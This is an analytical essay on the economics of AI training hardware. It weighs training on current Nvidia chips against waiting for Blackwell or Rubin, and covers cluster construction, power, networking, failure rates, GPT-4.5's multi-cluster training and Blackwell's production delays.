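A developer with a finished building and a fixed power supply may be limited by power rather than money, so it cares about speed per watt. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts the GB200 only 47% ahead of the H100 on that measure. A developer that can get only a fixed number of chips cares about speed per chip, the measure that most favours waiting.

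Peak BF16 speed more than tripled from the A100 to the H100, but Patel and Nishball describe the gain per dollar as poor because Nvidia raised the price so much. They attribute most of the price increase to Nvidia's profit margins. For serving models to users, the A100 was cheaper to own. Developers bought H100s anyway, because large training runs benefit most from raw speed. Cost alone is an incomplete measure, since a developer in a race may pay for speed even if each operation costs as much as before.

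Older chips also get faster while developers wait for new ones. In a test that trained a model of GPT-3's size on 128 H100s, Patel and Nishball found that utilisation in BF16 rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December, purely through better Nvidia software. In FP8 it rose from 29.5% to 39.5%. Developers with H100s got the BF16 gain of more than half without buying anything, and it is about as large as the gain in peak speed per dollar from moving to the GB200.

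A new chip starts with immature software, while the old chip's software has improved for years. If the GB200 had started at 34% utilisation while the H100 was at 54%, each GB200 chip would have been only 1.57 times as fast as an H100, and the developer would have gained nothing per dollar. This comparison is made up, since utilisation depends on the model and the cluster, but it shows why *r* can be far lower on the day of delivery than on the specification sheet.

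MLPerf Training, a set of standard tests that time how long a system takes to train a model to a target accuracy (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*), provides measured training speeds for the two most recent steps. *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (快科技, 2026) reports that in the June 2026 round, GB300 racks trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the same number of GB200 racks. The two chips have the same peak BF16 and FP8 speeds, so the gain came from 4-bit arithmetic, more memory and a higher power limit. In November, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Rubin racks trained up to twice as fast as GB300 racks.

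Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, estimate the cost of owning each chip at $1.84 an hour for the GB200, $2.36 for the GB300 and $3.57 for Rubin. Together with the speeds, these give the gain per dollar:

| Step | Speed gain per chip | Increase in cost | Gain per dollar | Run length needed per month of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to GB200 | 2.5 (peak) | 1.6 | 1.56 | 2.8 months |
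| GB200 to GB300 | up to 1.6 (measured) | 1.28 | up to 1.25 | 5 months |
| GB300 to Rubin | up to 2 (measured) | 1.51 | up to 1.32 | 4.1 months |

The last column is r ÷ (r − 1). A developer with a fixed budget benefits from waiting one month for Rubin only if its run would take more than about four months on GB300s. The measured gains are the best results across several tests, so typical gains are probably smaller.

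MLPerf tests last minutes, which makes them a weak guide to runs of several months, and their results depend heavily on the number of chips used. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Completes DeepSeek-V3 Training Benchmark in 4.14 Minutes* (2026) reports the time for 1,024 Rubin chips on a test based on the 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June the cloud company CoreWeave took 2.02 minutes on the DeepSeek-V3 test with 8,192 GB300s. Per chip, Rubin appears almost four times as fast as the GB300, but most of the difference arises because 8,192 chips share such a short job inefficiently. In Nvidia's own comparison, Rubin is at most twice as fast.

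Nvidia projects a larger gain for Rubin than the MLPerf results suggest. It estimates that training a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in one month would take a quarter as many Rubin chips as GB200s. After accounting for the difference in cost, that would be about 2.1 times the computing per dollar. Multiplying the two best MLPerf gains gives 3.2 times the speed of a GB200 and 1.65 times the computing per dollar. The projection may still turn out right for very large models, which the tests don't cover, but a cautious buyer would plan on a smaller gain.

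### Training on Blackwell now or waiting for Rubin

Nvidia's Rubin chips are already on sale, so in December 2026 developers are waiting for a cluster of them large enough to train on. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected reports that manufacturing problems could delay the systems (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported that shipments began in August, and Nvidia then met the $20 billion forecast.

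On December 1, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said the company was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. This is Nvidia's fastest start for any product. Those racks hold at least 72,000 chips, shared among all customers. A cluster of 100,000 Rubin chips takes about 1,400 racks, so at the December rate it would need Nvidia's entire output for six weeks.

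Buck said that installing an AI data centre on a prepared site usually takes about six months. Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn plan to sell factory-assembled containers with seven Rubin racks each, which could cut this to as little as 14 days. A developer without a site under way will therefore probably wait six months or more.

A developer with 100,000 GB300s wants to match the largest models of 2026, which Nesov put at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% utilisation in BF16, the run would take about 150 days, or 4.9 months. With the same number of Rubin chips, each twice as fast, it would take half as long. If the Rubin cluster is six months away, the developer should start now, because the run will finish before the new chips are running. If the cluster is two months away, the developer should wait, because the run will then finish about 4.5 months from now, about two weeks earlier than if it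 started today.

In FP8 at 35% utilisation, the same run would take only 86 days on the GB300s, and waiting two months for Rubin would delay the model by more than two weeks. A developer that trains well in FP8 has less reason to wait, unless it expects Rubin to come close to its 3.5-fold advantage in peak FP8 speed. Even at that ratio, it would finish only a few hours sooner by waiting two months.

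A developer planning a model five times as large is in a different position. On the 100,000 GB300s, in FP8, the run would take 14 months. Suppose the developer can have one of several larger or newer clusters in six months:

| Cluster available in six months | Speed-up | Finish, in months from now |
|---|---|---|
| None: train on 100,000 GB300s | 1 | 14.1 |
| 100,000 Rubin chips | 2 | 13.1 |
| 200,000 GB300s | 2 | 13.1 |
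| 200,000 Rubin chips | 4 | 9.5 |

Switching to better chips saves only a month, as does doubling the number of chips. Doing both saves more than four and a half months. Waiting for the Rubin cluster of 200,000 chips would be worthwhile for any delay up to 10.6 months. However, that cluster costs about three times as much per hour to run as the 100,000 GB300s, so part of its advantage comes from a bigger budget.

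Training should start more smoothly on Rubin than it did on Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues point out that Rubin can run the low-level arithmetic routines that engineers wrote for Blackwell, whereas Blackwell couldn't run those written for the H100. Engineers will still have to tune the routines to get the most out of Rubin. The Rubin rack is also simpler to build, and Nvidia has already worked on the connections between chips that caused trouble in Blackwell racks. Using a value of *r* near the measured one in the formula is therefore more reasonable for Rubin than it would have been for Blackwell.

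### The value of waiting under uncertainty

Economists studied this problem long before AI developers faced it. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On Technological Expectations* (1976) that firms often put off buying a new machine because they expect a better one soon. Rapid progress can therefore slow the adoption of new technology, and a firm that seems behind may be right to wait.

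Yves Balcer and Steven Lippman's *Technological Expectations and Adoption of Improved Technology* (1984) models a firm that must pay to upgrade its equipment, while improvements of unknown size arrive at unknown times. The firm's best policy is to upgrade once its equipment lags the best available by more than a certain margin, which depends on how fast the firm expects the technology to improve. A firm can therefore be right to refuse a machine and later right to buy the same one, if no better machine has appeared and the firm no longer expects one soon.

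An AI developer that passes over Blackwell to wait for Rubin should therefore order Blackwell after all if Rubin is delayed long enough.

A firm has another reason to wait when a purchase is hard to undo. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel treat the chance to invest at any time as something like a financial option, which the firm uses up by investing. The firm should therefore wait until the project is worth clearly more than it costs. In their simulations, with plausible values, the project had to be worth about twice its cost before the firm should invest.

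If the cost is fixed, the required ratio of value to cost is β ÷ (β − 1), where β is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (ρ − δ)β − ρ = 0

Here σ measures how much the project's value swings in a year, ρ is the interest rate, and δ is the share of the value that the firm gives up by waiting a year. With σ at 20% and both ρ and δ at 4%, β is 2 and the ratio is 2, so a firm should wait on a project worth 1.5 times its cost.

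AI developers give up much more by waiting, since a model that would lead the field today may be ordinary a year later. Setting δ to 50% and keeping the other inputs the same lowers the ratio to 1.04, so the developer should invest almost as soon as the project breaks even. If the value also swings by 50% a year, the ratio is 1.27. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can measure δ for a frontier model. Still, a high δ removes most of the option value, and the rest depends on how uncertain the developer is about the hardware or the model. Renting reduces the option value further, because a developer that can end its contract hasn't made an irreversible purchase.

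### When the delivery date slips

A developer that cares only about its average finish date can use the average wait for *w* in the formula, as long as that average includes the chance of delays. In the 25,000-chip case, suppose the larger cluster is due in six months. Starting now gives a finish in month 12. Waiting gives a finish in month 9 if the cluster arrives on time, or month 15 after a single six-month slip. If only one slip is possible, waiting gives an earlier average finish only when the chance of that slip is below one half. If each new date is as likely to slip as the last, that chance has to be below one third.

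The decision changes once the developer has already waited. Say that in month 6 the builder announces another six months of delay. Starting on the old 25,000 chips now means finishing in month 18, and waiting means finishing in month 15, so the developer should keep waiting. It will finish three months later than if it had never waited, but it can no longer choose that option. If the date slips by another six months in month 12, waiting is still faster, with a finish in month 21 instead of month 24.

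Each of these decisions is correct given the information available, but together they make the model very late. The formula includes only the remaining wait, so a series of moderate delays never triggers a change of plan. A developer should learn from each delay and trust a second estimate of "six more months" less than the first. Once it expects to wait more than nine months longer, it should start training on the hardware it has.

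The developer can also avoid the trap by starting the run on the old cluster at once and treating the new one as a possible upgrade. If the 100,000 chips arrive in month 6 and it can move the half-trained model to them, it finishes in month 7.5. If it can't move the model, it can train again from scratch on the new chips and finish in month 9, the same as if it had waited. If the chips never come, it still finishes in month 12.

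Patel and Nishball estimate that owning an H100 costs $1.42 an hour. At that rate, running 25,000 of them costs about $26 million a month, so a run abandoned after six months would use up about $156 million worth of computing, half the cost of the whole training job. This insurance could well be sensible for a developer with competitors close behind, but only if the developer has no better use for the old cluster.

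Longer-range plans face the same risk of delay. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that Huang's reassurances in July didn't address a rumour that the new Kyber racks would slip from 2027 to 2028. NVIDIA said in November that its roadmap was on track. A developer that skipped Rubin racks to wait a year for a system twice as fast would finish sooner only if its run would take more than two years on the Rubin racks. If the faster system slipped by a year, the run would have to take more than four.

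### Keeping the old cluster busy

While a developer waits, its old cluster can run experiments or serve customers. This changes what the developer gives up by waiting, but less than one might expect, because the large run uses the same amount of computing on either cluster.

For the three-month run, a cluster 2.5 times as fast that arrives in three months is later than the formula allows. If the developer starts now, it has its model in month 3, but the old cluster can do nothing else until then. If it waits, it has the model in month 4.2. The old cluster is free for experiments the whole time, but the new one is busy for 1.2 months, in which it could have done three months of the old cluster's work. Waiting therefore saves no computing, but it lets the developer run three months of experiments earlier and delays the model by 1.2 months.

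Waiting can be worthwhile if experiments done in the meantime improve the run. At the threefold yearly software progress that Epoch AI assumes, three months of progress makes each operation about 1.3 times as effective. Including this progress in the formula raises the longest sensible wait from 1.8 months to 2.0 for a three-month run and a chip 2.5 times as good, and from 9 months to almost 11 for the 12-month run and a cluster four times as large. The developer gets this gain only if it learns enough while it waits, and for that it needs chips for experiments.

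Developers can use an old cluster to serve customers for years. Patel and Nishball say that hardware has to stay useful for four to six years to make economic sense. The A100 still had an advantage in serving cost more than three years after its launch, which suggests that hardware can stay useful that long. A developer with plenty of paying users therefore gives up revenue if it uses its old cluster for a long training run.

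Developers may do better to serve models on Rubin and train on older chips. Ibarra and colleagues calculate, from CoreWeave's measurements on a pre-production rack, that Rubin cuts the cost of serving a model by a factor of 1.5 compared with the Blackwell GB200 at ordinary speeds, and by a factor of three when each user needs very fast answers. For training, the cost falls by a factor of about 1.65 at best. A developer with many customers who pay for speed would earn most by serving them on its first Rubin racks and continuing to train on Blackwell.

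## The wait for clusters of 100,000 H100 chips

Nvidia was selling the H100 in volume by early 2023, but nobody had 100,000 of them training one model until the second half of 2024. Developers had to wait for more than the chips, because a cluster of that size needs as much power in one place as tens of thousands of homes, and a far bigger network than they had built for their A100 clusters.

### Power and buildings

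In June 2024, Patel and Nishball estimated that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts. Each chip draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server adds about 575 watts per chip. Storage, switches and other equipment add roughly another 10%. The total is about 1,400 watts per chip, or 140 megawatts for the cluster, close to their estimate. El Capitan, the largest supercomputer at an American national laboratory, needs 30 megawatts.

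Earlier AI clusters were also much smaller. Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, estimate that Microsoft's Iowa cluster for OpenAI held about 25,000 A100s in part of one building and used about 19 megawatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has four times as many chips but needs about eight times the power, or about 150 megawatts. In June 2024 no single data-centre building had room for that much additional power, so a 100,000-chip cluster usually meant several buildings on one campus.

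Money was less of an obstacle for the biggest companies. The servers cost more than $4 billion, while a year's electricity costs about $124 million, or 3% of that. A developer could have paid several times the usual price for power without changing its budget much, but getting a grid connection would still have taken time.

Patel and Nishball were tracking more than 15 planned sites that would eventually be large enough. Such sites take a long time to build. Ontiveros and colleagues report that Oracle took 16 months to go from breaking ground to first operations in Abilene, Texas, and that Microsoft's site in Wisconsin still wasn't running more than two years after construction began.

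xAI was far quicker. It took over an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and NVIDIA reported in October 2024 that the two companies had built the 100,000-chip Colossus cluster there in 122 days. Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Starting with a finished shell probably saved xAI a lot of time. Nvidia sold xAI the chips and the network, so it had a reason to advertise the speed, but even a rough doubling of its figure would be fast.

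### Connecting the chips

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. Training a model with 1.8 trillion parameters takes about 10.8 terabytes of memory for the parameters and the extra numbers the training method keeps for each one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least 135 chips. Developers therefore split each copy across many chips and run many copies at once, each on different documents.

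The amount of communication depends on how the chips share the work. The eight chips in a server split individual matrix multiplications and exchange results constantly. Different servers handle successive layers of the model and pass results along less often. Copies of the model combine their adjustments only once per training step, so the chips running them can be further apart.

Connecting every chip to every other at full speed takes layers of switches. If each switch has *k* ports, three layers can connect *k*³ ÷ 4 chips. Nvidia's InfiniBand switches for the H100 had 64 ports, so three layers can connect only 65,536 chips, too few for a 100,000-chip cluster. A fourth layer needs a third more transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. Ethernet switches with 128 ports can connect over 500,000 chips in three layers, which is one reason some builders, including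 xAI, chose Ethernet.

Longer links cost more. Cheap transceivers reach about 50 metres. Those that reach between 500 metres and two kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much, and those that reach further cost more than ten times as much. Builders therefore divide a cluster into islands, with full-speed connections inside each island and slower ones between them. In Meta's design for clusters of up to 32,000 chips, the links between the eight islands are seven times slower than the links within them. Placing different copies of the model on different islands keeps most of the traffic off the slow links.

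A cluster of 100,000 H100s is far from a physical limit on the size of training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that a three-month run can use up to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with good utilisation, more than 30 times what such a cluster can do in that time.

### Keeping a run going

Patel and Nishball assume that each chip's network link works for five years on average before it fails. Five years is about 2.6 million minutes, so in a cluster with 100,000 links, one fails about every 26 minutes on average, even if the cluster is brand new and every link works at the start. Microsoft and OpenAI used a module that halves the number of links, which raises the estimate to 42 minutes.

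Chips fail too. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses a rate of one failure per H100 every 50,000 hours, which means one every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000. If these failures come on top of the link failures, the cluster has a failure about every 14 minutes.

If the cluster saves the state of the run every 100 steps and each step takes two seconds, a failure can waste up to 229 chip-days of work, and restarting takes more time. Patel and Nishball estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster that recovered this way would spend more time restarting than training. A better method is to keep spare servers running and have them copy the current state from the memory of other chips, which takes about 1.6 seconds. This reduces the loss to around four chip-days per failure. Most leading developers had this working by mid-2024, but many smaller firms did not.

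Slow chips can harm a training run as much as broken ones, since the rest of the cluster has to wait for them. In his 2024 talk *System Design for Next-Gen Frontier Models*, Patel described a ByteDance run on about 20,000 chips that lost 25% of its speed because of a single GPU, which Nvidia considered to be working properly.

New hardware makes all of this worse. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recalls that developers used to start their largest runs on some of the first chips off the production line, surrounded by new processors, network cards and packaging. Rare faults that factory tests had missed appeared once training began at scale. Often nobody had seen the error messages before, so people had to watch the run around the clock.

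### What 100,000 H100s can do

Patel and Nishball's 31.5-fold rise in peak speed over GPT-4's cluster has three sources:

5 (more chips) × 3.17 (faster chips) × 2 (FP8 instead of BF16) ≈ 31.7

A cluster of 100,000 H100s training in FP8 at 35% utilisation would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 28 times GPT-4's training compute. It could repeat GPT-4's training run in about four days.

Only the fivefold increase in the number of chips required a bigger cluster. A developer with 20,000 H100s, as many chips as OpenAI had for GPT-4, could have used 3.2 times GPT-4's compute in 100 days of training in BF16, or 5.5 times in FP8. Amazon's cloud business announced in July 2023 that customers could rent up to 20,000 H100s in one cluster, though it may not have had that many free for any one customer.

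In a 2025 video about GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff said that each whole version number had stood for a 100-fold increase in compute. Even 100,000 H100s would need about 360 days in FP8 to provide 100 times GPT-4's training compute.

### The largest H100 clusters

The table lists the largest H100 clusters whose dates and sizes are reasonably firm. The last column gives the compute of a 100-day run in BF16 at 40% utilisation, as a multiple of GPT-4's training compute. In FP8, the multiples would be about 1.75 times as high.

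| Cluster | Date | H100s, or equivalent | 100-day run, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, one building in Arizona | 2023 | 29,000 | 4.6 |
| Microsoft, system in a supercomputer ranking | November 2023 | 14,400 | 2.3 |
| Meta, chips used for Llama 3.1 405B | First half of 2024 | 16,000 | 2.5 |
| xAI, Colossus | October 2024 | 100,000 | 16 |
| Microsoft, two buildings in Arizona | By January 2025 | 58,000 | 9.2 |

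*Microsoft and OpenAI.* The Arizona figures come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, which dates each building from satellite images. The 14,400-chip system appears in Lockwood's notes on Microsoft's supercomputers. OpenAI probably did at least part of the work for GPT-4.5 at the Arizona site.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it published in July 2024, on about 16,000 H100s for two to three months, using roughly twice GPT-4's compute. Patel and Nishball listed Meta among the companies racing to build 100,000-chip clusters. Meta's later Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute, though Epoch AI notes that it didn't clearly beat rival models.

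xAI's Colossus cluster made Grok 3 possible. Completing the estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 90 days on 100,000 H100s would have required 60% of the chips' peak speed in BF16, or 30% in FP8. xAI probably trained in FP8 or had more than 100,000 chips for part of the run. The extra chips are plausible because xAI was already doubling the cluster in October 2024.

Colossus has since grown to the equivalent of about 276,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. In May 2026, nearly two years after xAI hurried to build the cluster for one model, Anthropic agreed to rent all of it.

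### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the best-documented case of a developer planning a model around a cluster that didn't exist yet. OpenAI released it on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as the company's largest model, trained on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, but doesn't name a site.

That April, OpenAI published a video, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, in which its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, and colleagues discussed the work. Deciphr AI's automated notes on the video, also titled *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, quote the team as saying it started "basically two years ago", when it knew that "a big new cluster" was coming online. That was around spring 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. The team prepared for about a year before training began. It did large trial runs to reduce the risk of failure, and the model's designers worked closely with the designers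 of the computing systems for the last six to nine months.

Training would then have started around spring 2024. Epoch AI estimates from other evidence that it probably began in May and ended in September. In June, Patel and Nishball wrote that OpenAI had admitted it had only recently started training its next tier of model. These dates are all approximate, but they fit together well.

The size of the run is much less certain. Epoch AI estimates 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The table converts this range into training compute, using the same utilisation figures as before.

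| H100s | Days | BF16, relative to GPT-4 | FP8, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 90 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 63,000 | 122 | 12 | 21 |
| 100,000 | 165 | 26 | 46 |

The middle row uses the geometric mean of each range. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 was the next order of magnitude after GPT-4. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* also estimates about a tenfold increase, guessing that OpenAI used five times as many parameters and twice as much data. A tenfold increase is close to the middle row in BF16 and at the bottom of Epoch AI's range in FP8. A blog post, *Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement*, cites a remark in the launch video that OpenAI trained the model aggressively at low precision. This suggests FP8 or something similar, and therefore a smaller cluster for the same compute.

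Either way, the range is further evidence that Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 is too low, since even 40,000 chips running in BF16 would have done that much in 47 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run in the middle row would cost about $370 million, nearly twice Epoch AI's rough estimate of the pretraining cost.

It is also unclear where OpenAI trained the model. In the same 2024 talk, Patel showed a picture of Microsoft's Arizona site and said that it had about 100,000 GPUs and that OpenAI was making GPT-5 there. (GPT-4.5 was probably OpenAI's first attempt at a GPT-5.) But Epoch AI's satellite record lists only one building, with the equivalent of 29,000 H100s, until January 2025, and the site passes 100,000 only in September 2025. Ontiveros and colleagues date a second building, with H200s (H100s with more memory), to 2024, which would bring the total to about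 58,000 in time for at least part of the run. They date the last two buildings, which they say have Blackwell chips, to 2025.

So Arizona probably had no cluster of 100,000 H100s when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5. Tootoonchian's explanation in the video supports this. In the passage Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*, he says that OpenAI needed more compute and "that compute was not available as part of one cluster", so it had to train on several. Those clusters might have been the two Arizona buildings, or Arizona and somewhere else. If Epoch AI's satellite dates and its minimum of 40,000 chips are both right, at least 11,000 of the chips were outside Arizona.

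The run's failure rate was high at first and fell as the team learned what was going wrong. Training was initially so slow that the status tracker showed about two years to completion, and performance jumped once the team had fixed a few problems. One fault made the run crash every hundred to every thousand steps. With two-second steps, a crash every thousand steps is about as frequent as Patel and Nishball's link failures. The cause was a bug in a simple summation in PyTorch, a widely used software library, and fixing it removed several problems that had looked unrelated. The waiting formula assumes that new hardware runs at full speed from the first day, which wasn't true here.

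According to the notes on the video, the project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. The resulting model was also very expensive to serve.

### Construction or choice

Microsoft was short of data-centre space. In the third quarter of 2023 it leased nearly as much capacity as the whole North American market did in all of 2022, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. It was also building its own data centres and renting from CoreWeave and Oracle. A company that wanted to hold back its largest runs is unlikely to have done this. Tootoonchian's remark about the lack of a single cluster is direct testimony that construction limited OpenAI too.

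OpenAI had a lot of computing power in 2024, but not enough chips with fast connections between them. It spent roughly $5 billion on research and training compute, enough to rent about 285,000 H100s for the whole year at $2 an hour. The real fleet included older chips, and some of the spending figures are projections that OpenAI showed investors, so the true number could easily be half that. Even then, OpenAI had the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s, spread over different sites and jobs. If the final run of GPT-4.5 cost $370 million, it took about 7% of the money. OpenAI chose to spend most of the rest on experiments and smaller models.

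The waiting formula helps separate the two explanations. Suppose a developer had 29,000 H100s free at the start of 2024 and could train in FP8. A model with ten times GPT-4's compute would take 124 days on those chips and 36 days on 100,000, so waiting for the larger cluster made sense only if it would arrive by the end of March. A run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest that 100,000 H100s could do in 100 days, would take 345 days on the smaller cluster, so waiting made sense if the larger one would arrive by early September. Colossus, the first cluster of this size, came into use at about that time or slightly later. Waiting was therefore a close call for the larger run and a mistake for the smaller one.

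OpenAI's approach roughly fits this arithmetic. It started training on the chips it could link together instead of waiting for 100,000 H100s in one place. It spent most of the year before that on preparation, which it needed to do anyway. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have started sooner if the cluster had been ready in 2023, because the team planned its preparation around the cluster's expected arrival. Chen also told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's focus on reasoning models was part of the reason for the long gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

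The record mostly supports the view that developers had to wait for larger clusters to be built before training models with well above ten times GPT-4's compute. But from late 2023, clusters of 15,000 to 30,000 H100s could have trained a model with two to eight times GPT-4's compute in 100 days, and developers who had such clusters mostly used them for something else. Meta is a partial exception, since Llama 3.1 405B used about as much compute as its 16,000 chips could deliver in the time.

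Epoch AI's satellite record only partly supports the construction explanation, because a finished building may still be half empty. If Microsoft didn't fill its first Arizona building with H100s until well into 2024, OpenAI had less choice than these numbers suggest.

### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get 100,000 chips in one place can try to connect smaller clusters. Lockwood calls this multicluster training and compares it to running one tightly connected job across several national supercomputers. This works only if training sends little data over the slow links between clusters, so the developer puts separate copies of the model at separate sites.

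Light in a fibre takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. If chips that far apart shared individual matrix multiplications, they would have to exchange results 480 times per step in Epoch AI's example of a model with 120 layers, and would spend 2.4 seconds of every step waiting for light to arrive. If each site has its own copies of the model and the sites exchange adjustments once per step, the delay is a few milliseconds.

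The amount of data matters more. For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 bits for each adjustment, a site has to send about 29 terabits per step. Ontiveros and colleagues report that Microsoft planned a network of more than 300 terabits per second between its AI sites. At that speed, the exchange would take about a tenth of a second, or 5% of a two-second step. For a model with ten trillion parameters, it would take about half a second. On a link of 10 terabits per second, the exchange would take nearly three seconds even for the smaller model, longer than the step itself.

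Developers can cut the traffic further by having the sites merge their copies of the model only every few steps, but the copies diverge between merges, so the model may learn less from the same compute. In the GPT-4.5 video, OpenAI staff expected future systems of ten million chips to work in this looser way, with some parts not communicating with others.

Google had already trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra across several data centres in 2023, on its own chips. Patel and Nishball also described an unnamed major company that trained across several separate InfiniBand networks connected by ordinary data-centre Ethernet. To train GPT-4.5 on several clusters, OpenAI had to rework how its training software managed the state of the run. Tootoonchian said that the old software could barely have kept up at that scale, and wanted the network, rather than the training program, to handle network faults next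 time. OpenAI has since described a network design, MRC, that spreads each transfer over many paths and routes around failed links.

Linking sites makes it easier to find power as well as chips. In November 2025 Microsoft connected a new site in Atlanta to its Wisconsin site through a dedicated network (*From Wisconsin to Atlanta*). SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that this lets Microsoft draw on different power sources without exhausting the supply in any one place. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the Atlanta site alone could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month, compared with about eight times for 100,000 H100s in FP8.

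Developers will probably keep spreading their chips across several sites to get enough power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if growth continues, the leading system of 2030 will have two million chips and draw nine gigawatts, 60 times as much as a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

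## Blackwell's delay and the first large runs on it

Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, about six months before xAI had 100,000 H100s working on one model. A GB200 chip has 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so 100,000 of them match the peak speed of about 250,000 H100s. Developers got the new chips later than Nvidia had planned, and the first models linked to a cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips came out in 2026. Nvidia had faults to fix during those two years, but part of the wait was unavoidable because any new chip takes time to reach that scale.

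### The design flaw

According to Quartz, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in May 2024 that Blackwell would start shipping in the company's second financial quarter, from May to July, and then ramp up.

The first public report of the delay came on 3 August. *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) summarised a story from the tech news site The Information, whose sources included two people who helped to make the chip and its servers. The sources said that design flaws would delay the chips by three months or more, that large shipments were unlikely before the first quarter of 2025, and that Nvidia had told Microsoft about the problem that week. An Nvidia spokesperson said only that production was "on track to ramp" later in the year.

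On 28 August, Nvidia confirmed part of the story, acknowledging production problems that had required a change to the "GPU mask to improve production yield" (Fortune, 2024). A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and the factory uses light to copy that pattern onto silicon. Yield is the share of finished chips that work. A modern chip takes roughly three months to manufacture, so even a small correction to a mask can delay production by about that long.

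Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, gave a new schedule the same day, reported in The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4*. Customers had received samples in the second fiscal quarter. The production ramp would begin in the fourth, November 2024 to January 2025, and bring in several billion dollars in revenue that quarter.

A fair estimate of the resulting delay to Blackwell is three to six months, but it depends on which plan is used as the baseline. Production shipments slipped by about two quarters relative to Huang's statement in May. CRN's *Nvidia: Blackwell GPU Production Expected To Ramp Up In Q4* (2024) mentions a report that the first Blackwell design had moved from the third quarter to the fourth, a slip of one quarter. Fortune treated the new date as the late end of an existing plan to start shipping in the second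 half of 2024, which would mean no delay.

In October, Huang said more bluntly that Blackwell "was functional, but the design flaw caused the yield to be low", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*. Hsiao, in *Nvidia takes full Blackwell delay accountability*, dates the remark to a press conference on 23 October, days after rumours of a quarrel between Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. Huang said the fault was entirely Nvidia's.

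He added that a Blackwell computer needs seven different chips, which Nvidia had designed from scratch and had to bring into production at the same time. That makes a delay quite likely. If each chip had a 90% chance of being ready on time, and the chances were independent, the chance of all seven being on time would be only 48%.

### Why the 72-chip rack was hard to build

Fixing the mask gave Nvidia working chips, but most large buyers had ordered them in GB200 NVL72 racks, which join 72 chips so closely that they can act almost as one. An H100 server joins eight chips this way.

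NVIDIA packs so many chips into one rack to connect them with fast links. Each GB200 chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the others, counting both directions. An H100 reaches chips in other servers through a 400-gigabit network link, which carries 0.1 terabytes per second on the same basis, or one-eighteenth as much. The rack's fast links are copper, which can carry their signals only a metre or two. The chips therefore have to sit close together, which concentrates their heat.

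A GB200 rack produces a lot of heat. Its 72 chips draw 86 kilowatts at 1,200 watts each, and TechSpot puts the whole rack at 120 to 132 kilowatts. That is as much power as a dozen eight-chip H100 servers, which draw about 10 kilowatts each.

Air can't easily remove that much heat from one cabinet. Removing 120 kilowatts takes about five cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 20 degrees, compared with about 1.4 litres of water a second for the same warming. Nvidia therefore cools the rack with liquid, so the building needs pipes and pumps that an air-cooled data centre doesn't have, and every rack needs many joints that mustn't leak.

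The wiring caused as much trouble as the cooling. In an H100 server, the fast links stay inside a box that the manufacturer can test and replace as a unit. In a Blackwell rack, they run through a copper backplane, a panel of connections that every tray of chips plugs into. In August 2025 Patel and Nishball wrote that the backplane was still not very reliable, even after an extensive burn-in (a period of heavy use before the rack starts real work). Operators complained that the tools for finding the faulty part were poor. Patel and Nishball urged Nvidia to require stricter tests before its manufacturing partners handed over racks.

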